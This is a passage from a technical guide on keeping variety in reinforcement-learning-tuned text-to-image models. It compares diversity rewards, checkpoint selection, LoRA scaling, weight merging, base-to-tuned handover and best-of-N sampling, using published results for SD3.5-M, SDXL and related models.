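| SD3.5-M, HPSv2 | 8% | 9% | 23% | 24% |

DRIFT recovered more of the lost diversity than DiverseGRPO in every case, but neither came close to the untuned model. GARDO's DreamSim results were close to DiverseGRPO's. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT recovered about half of the lost diversity when measured with DreamSim embeddings, but only a fifth with CLIP embeddings. Part of this large gap may come from differences that CLIP doesn't capture, such as changes of composition. But we would also expect a gap if the model had partly learned to produce differences that DreamSim measures. I would treat the CLIP figures as the safer estimate of what another team might gain.

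At roughly equal diversity, DRIFT reached a higher normalized reward on SD3.5-M with PickScore (0.913) than DiverseGRPO (0.859) or plain GRPO (0.735). Its lead in diversity was smaller in a larger test with 200 prompts, where its DreamSim distance was 0.459 and GARDO's was 0.449.

No people judged these images. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs also trained on only 45 common animals, a much narrower task than most products face.

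### Rewarding a set for covering named alternatives

A distance bonus doesn't know which differences matter. If a team can list the alternatives it wants, it can reward a set for containing a good example of each. Onoda and colleagues do this with MultiMaxPO. A fixed scorer rates every image on each of D alternatives, and the value of a set of k images is

value of the set = Σ over alternatives d of (highest score on d in the set)

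The program first takes the maximum for each alternative, so one image can supply the woodcut and another the photograph. If it added up each image's scores before comparing images, it would look for one image that scored well on every alternative.

When every image belongs to exactly one alternative, and the model draws alternative d with probability q_d, the expected value is

Σ over d of [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

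For k = 1, this equals 1 for any mix, so scoring images one at a time doesn't reward diversity. For k of 2 or more, it is highest when all the alternatives are equally likely. Making an alternative slightly more likely raises it by k(1 − q_d)^(k−1) per unit of probability added. With eight images and a mix of 75% orange skulls and 25% woodcuts, a small increase in the share of woodcuts raises it 2,187 times as much as the same increase in the share of orange skulls.

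An image earns credit for an alternative only by beating the other images on it. Suppose the two woodcuts score 0.90 and 0.85 as woodcuts, and the orange skulls score 0.05. The better woodcut earns 0.05, the amount by which the set's best score would fall without it, and the other earns nothing. If the better woodcut were the only one, it would earn 0.85. (The full method averages such credits over many subsets of the group, so a good duplicate still earns something.)

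In their first test on images, Onoda and colleagues used seven colour categories computed from pixels, such as red, warm and dark. They drew 12 images for each prompt and took the best score for each colour. Their method raised the average of these scores from 0.236 in the untuned SD3.5-M to 0.370. GRPO with the same scores, but without comparisons across images, gave 0.227.

Their main test concerned people's appearance. They trained SD3.5-M on prompts for an unspecified person and tested it on 200 occupations, using five categories of perceived race. Their balance score is 0 if all images fall into one category and 1 if the categories are equally common. The table gives results from FairFace, a classifier they didn't use in training, along with an image-quality score and a CLIP score for how well images match their prompts.

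| Method | Balance | PickScore | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SD3.5-M | 0.494 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| GRPO, each image scored separately | 0.521 | 0.769 | 0.218 |
| GRPO, extra reward for rare categories | 0.561 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| Weak Guidance, applied at generation | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.156 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.225 |

MultiMaxPO improved balance without lowering either of the other scores. On FLUX.1-dev, the balance score rose less, from 0.387 to 0.581, after training with an eighth as many images per step.

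Balance across all prompts overstates the diversity that one user sees. All five categories appeared in only 19% of MultiMaxPO's 16-image batches, compared with 9% for the untuned model. A generator that produced each category with equal probability would include all five in 86% of batches. A team that wants varied batches should set its diversity target per prompt.

These results also depend entirely on automatic classifiers. The CLIP classifier that supplied the reward recognized only 52% of the White faces in a set of labelled photographs, so it probably rewarded some images for the wrong category. But balance still rose from 0.284 to 0.695 under a stricter check, which counted only images on which all three classifiers agreed.

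A studio could use the same approach to cover photographs, woodcuts, watercolours and line drawings when a prompt names no style. The approach needs a reliable scorer for each alternative and groups larger than the number of alternatives. It can't create a style that the model never produces, and it does nothing for kinds of variety that nobody listed.

### Comparing thousands of images with real ones

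Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use a collection of real images in place of a list. Their reward is based on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and the spread of image features in the two collections. For a single feature with averages μ and standard deviations σ, the distance would be

(μ_generated − μ_real)² + (σ_generated − σ_real)²

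If the real images have a standard deviation of 1 and a collapsed model's images have 0.2, the second term is 0.64. If the model's images are too varied, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the term is 0.25. FID therefore penalizes too much variety as well as too little, unlike a bonus that always increases with distance.

Computing FID normally takes about 50,000 images, and the result doesn't score individual images. Li and colleagues keep a set of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 of them with new ones and recompute FID. All 50 new images share the resulting reward. They repeat this for many sets of 50, train on the best quarter and regenerate all 5,000 images every ten steps.

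They trained SiT, a model that draws ImageNet categories and doesn't accept written prompts. FID, where lower is better, fell by 30%, from 8.30 to 5.77. The Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2 features fell by 28%, so the gain was not specific to the network that supplied the reward. But the improvement was negligible when they trained with the noisy sampler and tested with a deterministic one. Training the same model on ImageReward, which scores images one at a time, raised FID to 34.26 and filled the pictures with rainbow patterns. They did not use human judges.

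The reward also depends on having a collection of images with the desired variety. An animal-picture service might have thousands of suitable photographs, but no one has such a collection for "burning skull". And because 50 images share one reward, a malformed image can still receive a high reward if the other 49 are good.

### How a diversity bonus can go wrong

A diversity bonus can favor a bad image because its defect makes it different. Suppose a group has seven good, similar skulls and one with a melted jaw, which forms a cluster of its own. DiverseGRPO's bonus is 0.75 for each good skull and 1.98 for the melted one, so the melted skull gets the highest total unless its score is at least 1.23 points lower than the others'.

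DRIFT handles this case better if the scorer penalises the fault. If the good skulls get equal scores and the melted skull gets a lower one, the melted skull's quality advantage is −2.65 and its diversity advantage is +2.65. At λ = 0.5 the total is −1.32, so training still discourages it. If the scorer gives all eight the same score, only the diversity bonus remains, and the update makes the fault more likely. Capping the bonus doesn't help much, because a melted jaw may be no further from the group than a woodcut is.

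It is safer to give the bonus only to images that pass a separate check for quality and artifacts. Onoda and colleagues did something similar in their colour experiment by multiplying each colour score by PickScore, so that poor images counted less as examples of a colour. As with artifact rewards, the check must not reject good images in unusual styles.

A model can also earn the bonus through unimportant differences, such as putting the same face in front of eight different backgrounds, if the embedding responds strongly to backgrounds. With clustering, a program that always forms two clusters will split eight nearly identical skulls into two groups and reward the smaller one for a trivial difference.

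A team can catch most of this with the diversity tests described earlier, as long as the tests use a different embedding from the one used in training. If the DreamSim distance rises but other measures don't, the bonus is probably rewarding differences that users won't notice.

### When to go beyond a KL penalty

The published comparisons don't show that these methods beat a well-tuned KL penalty. DiverseGRPO's baseline had no KL penalty. DRIFT's baseline used β = 0.001, a tenth of the value Flow-GRPO used for PickScore, and Liu, Li and colleagues report no other value. That penalty recovered little of the lost variety. A stronger one might have recovered more, though it would probably have slowed learning.

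A team should therefore sweep β first, then check how diverse the acceptable images are once the model is reliable enough. If they are diverse enough, a diversity bonus only adds settings to tune and new ways to fail. A service that delivers one image per request usually won't need the bonus, because its customers never see the images from other seeds.

A diversity bonus makes sense when a tool shows several images at once and every β that preserves enough variety also keeps the model from reaching its reliability target. I would start with DRIFT's bonus and its separate advantages, and add the selection step and prompt noise only if they help in a separate test. The bonus has to stay on throughout training, as Lee and colleagues found with the variety reward for Krea's prompt expander.

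If images for different prompts all look glossy, correcting or replacing the scorer addresses the cause, while a higher β also slows useful changes. If the missing variety is easy to name, as with art styles or the people shown in different jobs, MultiMaxPO gives more control than a general distance measure. Even a perfectly tuned KL penalty would only preserve the reference model's proportions among equally good images, so it can't correct an imbalance already in that model.

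## Choosing, blending and combining checkpoints

A training run produces many candidate models, because the program can save the weights at any point. If a team ships the last one, the reliability and variety of its images depend on the length of the run. Comparing the saved checkpoints requires only generating some test images. The team can also mix checkpoints to get models that training itself did not produce.

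### Choosing from one run

Saving often is practical because an adapter is a small file, and Lee and colleagues could write a full training checkpoint in about 30 seconds. The interval should depend on progress rather than step count, since D²-Align trains its generator for only 20 steps while GRPO runs can last for thousands. Saving each time the reward rises by a twentieth of its expected gain yields about 20 candidates in either case.

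The team then runs its scorecard on every candidate and plots reliability against diversity. Suppose one run gives these results, which are invented:

| Step | Training reward | Acceptable images | Diversity of acceptable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 51% | 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.74 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 800 | 0.83 | 79% | 0.30 |
| 1,200 | 0.88 | 86% | 0.28 |
| 1,600 | 0.92 | 85% | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 89% | 0.24 |
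| 2,400 | 0.96 | 88% | 0.21 |

Step 1,600 is worse than step 1,200 on both measures, and step 2,400 is worse than step 2,000, so the team can discard both, even though one of them has the highest reward. A one-point difference in acceptable images could be noise, but both checkpoints also produce clearly less varied images.

A team can choose a checkpoint by setting a minimum on one measure and taking the checkpoint that does best on the other. If a tool needs at least 85% acceptable images, the team should use step 1,200, the most varied checkpoint that meets that minimum. If a studio wants a diversity of at least 0.30, it should use step 800, the most reliable checkpoint with that much diversity. A service that delivers one image can use step 2,000 if the model still draws the styles its customers ask for. The team should set the minimum before looking at the results and base it on the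 product, for example on how many bad images a customer will sort through.

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) used a different rule. The researchers generated 1,080 images per checkpoint, 24 for each of 45 prompts, with the same seeds every time. They put reward and diversity on scales that end at 1 and picked the checkpoint closest to a perfect score on both. This is a reasonable way to compare research methods, but unlike a fixed minimum, its result depends on how the scales are set. If each scale runs from the lowest to the highest value in the table above, step 800 is closest. Adding a checkpoint from later in the run, with 88% acceptable images and a diversity of 0.10, makes step 1,200 closest, although the models at steps 800 and 1,200 haven't changed.

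The winning checkpoint's score will also be slightly too high, because it won partly by luck. If ten equally good checkpoints each have a standard error of 1.5 points, and their errors are independent, the best will look about 2.3 points better than it is. Scoring all the checkpoints on the same prompts and seeds reduces this effect, and testing the final choice once on new prompts removes it.

### What stopping early can and cannot do

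The last checkpoint is a poor default because reward usually keeps rising after the images have stopped improving. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) tracked Stable Diffusion 1.5 during training on HPSv2.1. The reward rose and diversity fell throughout. Later checkpoints produced similar faces and the same spots of light in the background.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint avoids faults that appeared late in training, and it requires no more training if the team saved one. But it can't separate a gain from a loss that appeared at the same time. If the model learned to draw hands and to add gloss in the same 500 steps, every checkpoint has both or neither. A run with a different reward or KL penalty might separate them, which is one reason a KL penalty isn't equivalent to stopping early.

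Stopping early can also cut off skills that develop slowly. Zhang and Liu tested their model on position prompts at five points during the run. The last column covers prompts that used objects seen in training and that the original model never got right in 32 attempts.

| Training images | Correct, both objects in training | Correct, neither object in training | Correct, previously unsolved prompts |
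|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 25% | 3% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 25% | 14% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 40% | 45% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 42% | 41% |

A team that tracked only the prompts with new objects would have seen no progress between 26,000 and 44,000 images. A rule that stops training at the first flat result would have ended the run there, at 25%, although accuracy later reached 42%. The flat stretch at the end is also hard to interpret. Flow-GRPO's released model, which trained with larger groups and much more data, gets 94% of the prompts in the second column right, so accuracy on them can rise above 54%.

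It is therefore safer to continue the run for as long as the budget allows and choose a checkpoint afterwards. If the team has to stop a run, it should first check its hardest prompts separately and wait for several flat results in a row.

### Turning the adapter down

When the tuned model is a LoRA adapter, the team can apply it at partial strength. Each layer then uses

weights = base weights + λ × adapter's change

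where λ = 0 gives the original model and λ = 1 the tuned one. Zhang and Liu tried five values with the Flow-GRPO adapter. The table gives their results for position prompts, and the last column is 16 times pass@1.

| λ | pass@1 | pass@16 | Correct images in a batch of 16, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 9.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 13.8 |
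| 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 15.0 |

A user who sees only one image should get the full adapter. Lowering λ to 0.75 raises the failure rate from 6% to 14%, and this user doesn't benefit from variety between seeds.

A user who sees 16 images per prompt loses almost nothing at 0.75, because every prompt still has at least one correct image. At 0.5, about one prompt in 25 has none, and the user has to sort through six or seven wrong images in a typical batch. That may be acceptable for exploration if the remaining images are more varied. At 0.25, nearly one prompt in five has no correct image, which is probably too many.

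These figures don't show whether the images are more varied at λ = 0.5, because sixteen copies of one correct picture would also give a pass@16 of 1. Zhang and Liu report diversity only at λ = 0 and λ = 1. Diversity at partial strength probably lies between those two values, but it may not change evenly with λ. If most of the variety disappears by λ = 0.5, turning the adapter down that far brings back errors but little variety. The team has to measure the diversity of the correct images at each setting before choosing one.

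Failures are also concentrated in certain prompts, which the averages don't show. If every position prompt had the original model's 16% success rate, 94% of prompts would have at least one correct image among 16. Only 60% do, because the model almost never gets some prompts right. A team should list the prompts that fail at its chosen λ, since a good average doesn't help a user who needs one of them.

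Pass@16 changed by no more than 0.05 across the five settings on the four skills that training only sharpened, such as counting and colours. A studio that rarely specifies positions can therefore use a low λ and still find a correct image in most batches. It could also mix settings in a tool that shows eight images, drawing four at full strength and four at half. On position prompts, about six of the eight would be correct on average.

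Partial strength has a rough interpretation as a penalty. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, assume that the training loss is shaped like a bowl around the tuned weights. They then add a penalty of strength α for distance from the base weights, measured with the curvature of the same bowl. The new minimum lies at

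λ = 1 / (1 + α)

Half strength corresponds to α = 1, and quarter strength to α = 3. The bowl shape is plausible close to the tuned weights but less plausible halfway back to the base model, so the formula helps explain what the setting does but doesn't predict its results.

Trying eight values of λ requires no additional training, whereas each KL setting in Jena and colleagues' study took 32 GPU-hours to train, or 256 GPU-hours for the eight values tested with each combination of model and reward. Scaling the adapter tended to give the better trade-off between reward and diversity for models tuned on PickScore, while the KL penalty tended to do better for models tuned on HPSv2. A team can combine the two by training with a moderate penalty and then testing several adapter strengths for each promising checkpoint. It should also retest guidance, because the guidance strength that works best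 for the fully tuned model may not suit one with the adapter at half strength.

### Averaging the weights of several models

The same arithmetic works with more than two models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tuned one copy of a pretrained model for each of several rewards, then averaged the weights:

merged weights = λ₁ × (weights of model 1) + λ₂ × (weights of model 2) + …

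with the λs adding up to 1. This works if the merged model scores at least the weighted average of the separate models' scores on every reward. Suppose model A scores 0.9 for text and 0.5 for aesthetics, and model B the reverse. An equal mix should then score at least 0.7 on both.

Neural networks aren't linear, so this needn't hold in general. Rame and colleagues argue that it holds here because the copies start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to them. It fails for networks trained separately from scratch. In their tests on summarizing text with a language model, averaging the weights of two tuned models in different proportions gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as training a new model for every mix of the two rewards. A team can therefore train once per reward and choose the mix after seeing the results.

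A merged model may not retain the styles of its parent models. Averaging a model tuned for stark photographs with one tuned for lush paintings may produce pictures halfway between, the same bland compromise as in the earlier example of two groups of annotators. A tool meant to offer both styles should keep the two adapters separate and use each to generate half of every batch.

LoRA stores each layer's change as the product of two thin matrices. To combine adapters, the program has to average these products, because averaging the matrices separately gives the wrong result. With single numbers in place of matrices, let one adapter be 1 × 2 and the other 3 × 4. The average change is (2 + 12) / 2 = 7, but averaging the factors first gives 2 × 3 = 6.

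### Merging in practice at Krea

Lee and colleagues used merging at two points in Krea 2's training. During pretraining, they averaged checkpoints from the same run. This worked about as well as the usual technique of keeping a running average of the weights, and it didn't require memory for a second copy of the weights during training. The method of averaging made little difference. Averaging smooths out the random variation between nearby checkpoints, so we shouldn't expect it to restore variety that all of them have lost.

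They also merged the supervised fine-tuning checkpoints for separate visual domains into one general model. Merging helped less later in training because the directions of improvement began to conflict. They don't publish scores for the separate or merged checkpoints, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Conflicting changes weaken a merged model. If the photography model raises a weight by 1.0 and the illustration model lowers it by 0.6, their average raises it by 0.2, which is not what either model learned. Averaging dilutes each skill even without a conflict. In an equal mix of four models, a change that only one of them made keeps a quarter of its strength. At quarter strength, the Flow-GRPO adapter got 33% of position images right, compared with 94% at full strength. Changes that all four models share keep their full strength, so merging works better for models that learned much the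 same thing from different images than for specialists.

Lee and colleagues plan to replace merging with distillation from several teachers. During training, a student model generates its own images, guided by an expert model for the relevant domain. They report that this works with their internal expert models but haven't released results. Distillation avoids averaging conflicting weights, but a student that copies a narrow teacher should become narrow in that domain too.

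A team can also let an algorithm find the mix. Li and colleagues took eight checkpoints from one training run, had a small network propose the merging weights, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the proposals towards a lower FID, which compares generated images with real ones. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for one model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for a larger one. The baseline was strong because the original developers had already tuned their averaging by grid search. But these models generate images from ImageNet categories, not written prompts, and FID was both the reward and the test. For a text-to-image team with three or four checkpoints to merge, trying 20 random mixes on its own scorecard is simpler and optimizes the qualities the team cares about.

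### Starting with the base model and finishing with the tuned one

Scaling and averaging change the model equally at every denoising step. The method Sorokin and colleagues call combined generation instead uses the base model for a set number of steps, then switches to the tuned model. Since the early steps settle most of the composition, the base model lays out the picture and the tuned model finishes it.

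They tested this on models tuned with ReFL, a method that follows the gradient of the reward through a single step near the end of generation. Ordinary ReFL models needed many steps to improve a picture. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the tuned model had to run for at least 30 of the 40 steps to produce good pictures, leaving at most 10 for the base model.

Sorokin and colleagues therefore designed ImageReFL, a training method for a model used only in the last denoising steps. The method adds noise to a real photograph up to an intermediate step, has the model finish the picture, and trains it to raise the reward score. The ordinary denoising loss and an occasional standard ReFL step keep the model from overfitting. Because the composition comes from the photograph, the model learns to improve pictures it didn't lay out.

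The table gives results for models tuned on HPSv2.1. MPS is a preference scorer that none of these models trained on, and diversity is the average DINO distance between five images generated from the same prompt.

| Base model | Tuning | Base steps | Tuned steps | HPSv2.1 | MPS | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | ReFL | 0 | 40 | 37.8 | 15.50 | 0.172 |
| SD 1.5 | ReFL | 10 | 30 | 36.8 | 15.45 | 0.220 |
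| SD 1.5 | ImageReFL | 30 | 10 | 37.0 | 15.55 | 0.220 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 0 | 40 | 39.3 | 16.36 | 0.153 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 20 | 20 | 37.0 | 16.32 | 0.232 |
| SDXL | ImageReFL | 35 | 5 | 37.0 | 16.32 | 0.212 |

Switching from the base model to the tuned one after 10 steps raised diversity by 28% on SD 1.5, and switching after 20 steps raised it by 51% on SDXL. The training reward fell, but MPS hardly changed, so much of the lost reward may have come from overfitting. Most of the diversity gain comes from the switch itself. ImageReFL's images were as diverse on SD 1.5 and slightly less diverse on SDXL, so a team that already has a tuned model can try combined generation before training anything new.

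In a study where 20 participants compared rows of images, they judged ImageReFL's images more diverse than ordinary ReFL's in 69% to 77% of cases, depending on the base model and reward. They found ImageReFL's images more attractive in 69% to 73% of cases in three of the four setups, and in 46% in the fourth. Sorokin and colleagues chose the handover points that worked best for each model, so another team will have to run its own sweep. Testing handovers after 5, 10, 20 and 30 of 40 steps is a reasonable start.

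The main drawback is keeping two sets of weights in memory. A LoRA adapter avoids most of this extra memory use, because the program can load one base model and switch the adapter on partway through. The amount of computation depends on which steps use guidance. Sorokin and colleagues ran the base model with guidance, which takes two predictions per step, and the tuned model without it. Forty tuned steps therefore take 40 predictions, while 10 base and 30 tuned steps take 50, and 35 base and 5 tuned steps take 75.

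### A gradual handover

Jena and colleagues proposed a smoother version, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which blends the two models' predictions at every step:

prediction = γ(t) × base prediction + (1 − γ(t)) × tuned prediction

The weight γ starts at 1, when the image is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. A sudden switch is the special case where γ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. Blending needs predictions from both models whenever γ is between 0 and 1, so it can double the computation.

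Jena and colleagues tested AIG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, tuned on PickScore and HPSv2. Across several settings of each method, AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than adapter scaling or the KL penalty, though its lead was smaller for the models tuned on HPSv2. They measured diversity against the base model, which favours a method that starts every image with that model. But the 36 participants in a user study also found AIG's images more varied and better looking than the fully tuned model's.

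When Sorokin and colleagues tested AIG on SDXL tuned on HPSv2.1, its diversity was 0.233, almost the same as with a sudden switch, but its MPS score was lower, at 15.71 compared with 16.32. They tested only one AIG setting and were promoting a rival method, so the result doesn't settle which is better. It does suggest trying the sudden switch first, since it is simpler and needs less computation.

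Both approaches assume that a good image lies close to whatever the base model has started to draw. Jena and colleagues point out that this is usually true for style but may not be for counts or spatial relations. If the base model has begun a dog wearing a tie, the tuned model can improve the fur and the lighting, but it probably can't move the tie to the dog's left. With SD3.5-M, an early handover should therefore lose much of the gain on position prompts. These prompts need the tuned model from the first step, so a product could use the tuned model alone when a prompt specifies a spatial arrangement and the combination for other prompts.

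### Training only some of the steps

Some training methods use the same difference between early and late steps. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) started some images with a tuned model and switched to the base model partway through, the reverse of the order used in combined generation. The tuned model changed the result most when it controlled the noisy early steps. They concluded that standard training loses diversity because it optimizes those steps too hard.

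Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF) takes an image, adds noise up to a chosen step, and generates several completions from there. It updates only the steps after that point, so the overall structure stays the same while the model learns which details score well. The starting step moves within a window during training. One version picks the step with the largest reward gain after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting image.

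Barceló and colleagues report that HRF preserved more diversity than DDPO, the standard method they built on, without lowering the average reward. They tested it on a model that generates only faces, with rewards for aesthetics and for smaller or larger compressed files. A model can increase each of these rewards largely by changing texture and finish.

Neupane and colleagues argue instead that training should include the early denoising steps but update only a few steps at a time. A change to an early step affects the final image more, so the model needs fewer changes for the same gain. Updating a few steps also narrows the range of possible images less than updating every step. Their method, iADD, updates 5 of the 20 steps at first, then 10, 15 and finally all 20. During generation, it also drops unpromising half-finished images and branches the promising ones.

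Their ablations on Stable Diffusion 1.4 support this. At similar reward, updating any five steps kept more diversity than updating all 20, and choosing the steps from the whole range worked better than using only the late ones. The table compares methods on prompts about animals doing unusual things. Hard-prompt success is the share of images that reach a set CLIP score on prompts where the original model did badly. LPIPS is an average perceptual distance between 24 images generated from the same prompt.

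| Method | CLIP score | Hard-prompt success | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 0.353 | 18% | 0.753 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 62% | 0.762 |
| iADD | 0.383 | 78% | 0.769 |
| iADD with GRPO | 0.413 | 88% | 0.778 |

AIG's low success on hard prompts fits its weakness with layout. iADD clearly helps with those prompts, but the differences in LPIPS are small, and CLIP was both the training reward and the test metric. Branching and pruning also contribute to the result, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of steps.

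HRF and iADD probably disagree because their tasks differ. A file-size reward doesn't require a new composition, so leaving the early steps untrained does little harm. Drawing a whale riding a bike does require one, and a model that can change only the late steps has to change them a lot for a small gain. A team can therefore protect the early steps when tuning for fine detail, but has to train them, preferably a few at a time, when tuning for composition.

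### Releasing both ends

A developer can also let users choose the checkpoint. For example, Krea released its 12-billion-parameter model Krea 2 on June 22, 2026 as both Raw, the base model, and Turbo, the finished model.

Krea advises users to train adapters on Raw but run them on Turbo, and speed is one reason to do so. It recommends 52 steps with guidance for Raw (104 predictions per image) and 8 steps without guidance for Turbo (8 predictions), so Raw needs 13 times as many.

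Moving an adapter from Raw to Turbo, like merging, depends on the models sharing a base. They do, so a change learned on Raw should have roughly the same effect on Turbo. Krea reports that adapters trained on Raw work well on Turbo but publishes no measurements. A user should generate the same prompts with the adapter on both models and check whether the style, faces and small details carry over. The adapter can add a look that Turbo lacks, but it isn't designed to undo Turbo's loss of variety, part of which may come from distillation.

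Users also don't get the intermediate checkpoints. A studio might prefer a model with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning or distillation, as Tongyi-MAI offers with Z-Image. With Krea 2, it has to choose between Raw, a base model that Krea doesn't recommend for generating images, and Turbo, the finished model. Averaging the two probably wouldn't be a good substitute, because they need very different step counts and guidance, and the result might not work properly with either model's settings.

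Anyone who tunes Raw also takes over the job of balancing reliability against variety, including saving checkpoints and checking for artifacts, even though they may not have a test set. Krea's licence requires deployers to filter content or review it in an equivalent way, and Krea tells developers to run safety tests for their own application. Krea tested the released checkpoints for harmful output, but those tests can't cover an adapter trained later. A company with its own evaluation team gains a lot of freedom. A small shop that only wants good birthday cards is better off using Turbo as it is, or adding an adapter that someone else has already tested on Turbo.

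## Recovering diversity when images are generated

A team can still adjust the balance between reliability and variety after training. It can keep a less tuned checkpoint and generate more images per prompt, so that a person or a program can pick a correct one. Or it can use the tuned checkpoint and add variety when generating images.

### How many untuned images replace a tuned one

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, a November 2026 study, tested drawing more images from SD3.5-M and its Flow-GRPO version. None of the study's 398 prompts appeared in the tuned model's training. 258 of them describe harder combinations of objects that the reward's detector can recognize, such as three books and four bottles, and the other 140 include objects it can't recognize, such as a crown. Before generating any test images, the author fixed the main test, the guidance, the program that picks images and the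 budget of 16 images per prompt.

Three people who did not help design the study labelled the images without knowing which model had generated them. These human checks were not part of the original plan, but most had separate plans. The table shows how often a picked image from the original model was correct minus how often a single image from a tuned model was correct, in percentage points.

| Who picks from the original model's images | All prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
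|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, 16 images | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| The same, repeated on new images | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter model, 16 images | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| A person, up to 8 images | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

A person needs only about three images from the original model to match one from the tuned model when the prompt doesn't specify a position, but even eight fall far short when it does (52% against 92%). The labellers saw the original model's images for a prompt one after another, which may have slightly favoured that model, so the true gap on position prompts could be wider.

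The original model rarely draws the requested arrangement, so picking better among its images can't close the gap with the tuned model. Within 128 attempts, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the original didn't. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved ten of those 20.

Tuning doesn't help with every hard prompt. When a prompt asked for two counted groups, such as the books and bottles, the 8-billion-parameter model's pick was correct 37% of the time, compared with 18% for the tuned model's image. This may be because Flow-GRPO's training prompts count only one kind of object.

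### Picking without a person

A service that returns only one of the images it generates needs a program to choose it. The study's main picker uses a vision-language model to check whether each image shows the prompt, then keeps the image with the highest probability of "yes". In the planned test, an image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both accepted it. The image picked from 16 was correct for 58.8% of prompts, compared with 68.0% for a single image from the tuned model.

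At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, so the picker often chose an incorrect image when a correct one was available. Generating 32 images raised its success rate only to 60.3%.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. People put the tuned images 5.5 points ahead of the picked ones. On the same images, a judge based on an object detector put the tuned images 10.8 points ahead, while a vision-language judge put the picked images 0.5 points ahead. The detector accepted 90% of the correct tuned images but only 79% of the correct picks. It works much like the reward used in training, so it may favour images tuned to satisfy that reward. The vision-language judge accepted 35% of the wrong picks, compared with 19% of the wrong tuned images. A similar model had already ranked each pick above 15 other images, so the mistakes in the picks tend to be ones that such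 models miss. A team running this comparison should have people check the picked images.

With a picker that always agrees with the judge, the original model can even overtake the tuned one. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, used the evaluation score itself to pick. On the harder benchmark GenEval2, they got these scores:

| Images per prompt | Original SD3.5-M | Flow-GRPO |
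|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 |

In half of all batches of 16 images, the best one is in the top 4% of what the model draws for that prompt, and in half of all batches of 128, it is in the top 0.5%. Tuning that improves typical images but loses some rare, excellent ones therefore helps less as the batch grows. This doesn't happen with every reward. Wang and Ying used a different preference scorer to test models tuned on PickScore, and the tuned models kept about the same lead at every batch size.

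### When to keep the less tuned checkpoint

Generating one image takes 1.75 seconds on an A100 GPU, while generating and ranking 16 takes 28.7 seconds. If training makes it possible to generate one image per prompt instead of 16, the time saved offsets 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. The owner of the Flow-GRPO code says its training takes about 2,000 GPU-hours, which doubles the number of prompts to about 267,000.

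If users pick from three images themselves, each prompt takes only 3.5 extra seconds, so 1,000 GPU-hours of training saves compute overall only after about a million prompts. A studio tool that shows a grid of images can therefore keep the less tuned checkpoint for most prompts. If the tuned version is a LoRA adapter, the tool can switch it on when a prompt specifies a position. A busy service that returns a single image should use the tuned model, because picking from 16 images takes much more compute and is still slightly less accurate.

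Sampling from the original model instead of the tuned one may add only modest variety. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* estimates that 32 images of one prompt are equivalent to 4.3 clearly different images for the original model and 3.1 for the tuned model. If a program returns only the selected image, the user doesn't see this difference. The study assessed whether images matched their prompts but not whether they were well drawn, so a team still has to compare artifact rates.

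### Lowering guidance

Lowering guidance is the cheapest way to get more variety from a finished model. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes guidance as sharpening the distribution of images. For an image x and guidance strength w, guided sampling roughly follows

p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w

where p(prompt | x) measures how well the image fits the prompt. Suppose an orange skull fits "burning skull" 1.5 times as well as a woodcut skull, and the two are otherwise equally common. The model then draws 1.5 orange skulls for each woodcut at w = 1, about 6 at w = 4.5 and 17 at w = 7.

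Turning guidance off altogether usually costs too much reliability. The best-of-N study tried four strengths with the original SD3.5-M on 87 separate prompts, using the two automatic judges:

| Guidance | One image correct | Pick from 16 correct | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (off) | 22% | 42% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 4.5 | 44% | 57% | 77% |
| 7 | 45% | 58% | 76% |

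Changing the strength between 2.5 and 7 makes little difference to someone who sees 32 images, so a studio could use 2.5 and lose little. A user who sees only one image does better with at least 4.5.

The best setting differs between models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, found that a strength of 7 gave SD3.5-Large its best single images on GenEval2, but 3.5 did better after a few more draws. With FLUX.1-dev, 3.5 did better than both 1 and 7 at every batch size.

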